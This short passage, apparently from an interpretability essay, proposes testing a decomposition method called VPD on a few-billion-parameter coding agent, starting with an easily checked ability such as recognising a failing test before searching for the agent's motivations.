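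Researchers could test readiness more fairly by running a targeted decomposition of a coding agent with a few billion parameters and reporting the adversarial results alongside the edits. They could first look for an ability whose effects are easy to check, such as recognising a failing test. If VPD couldn't isolate that ability, there would be little point in spending compute on a search for the agent's motivations.
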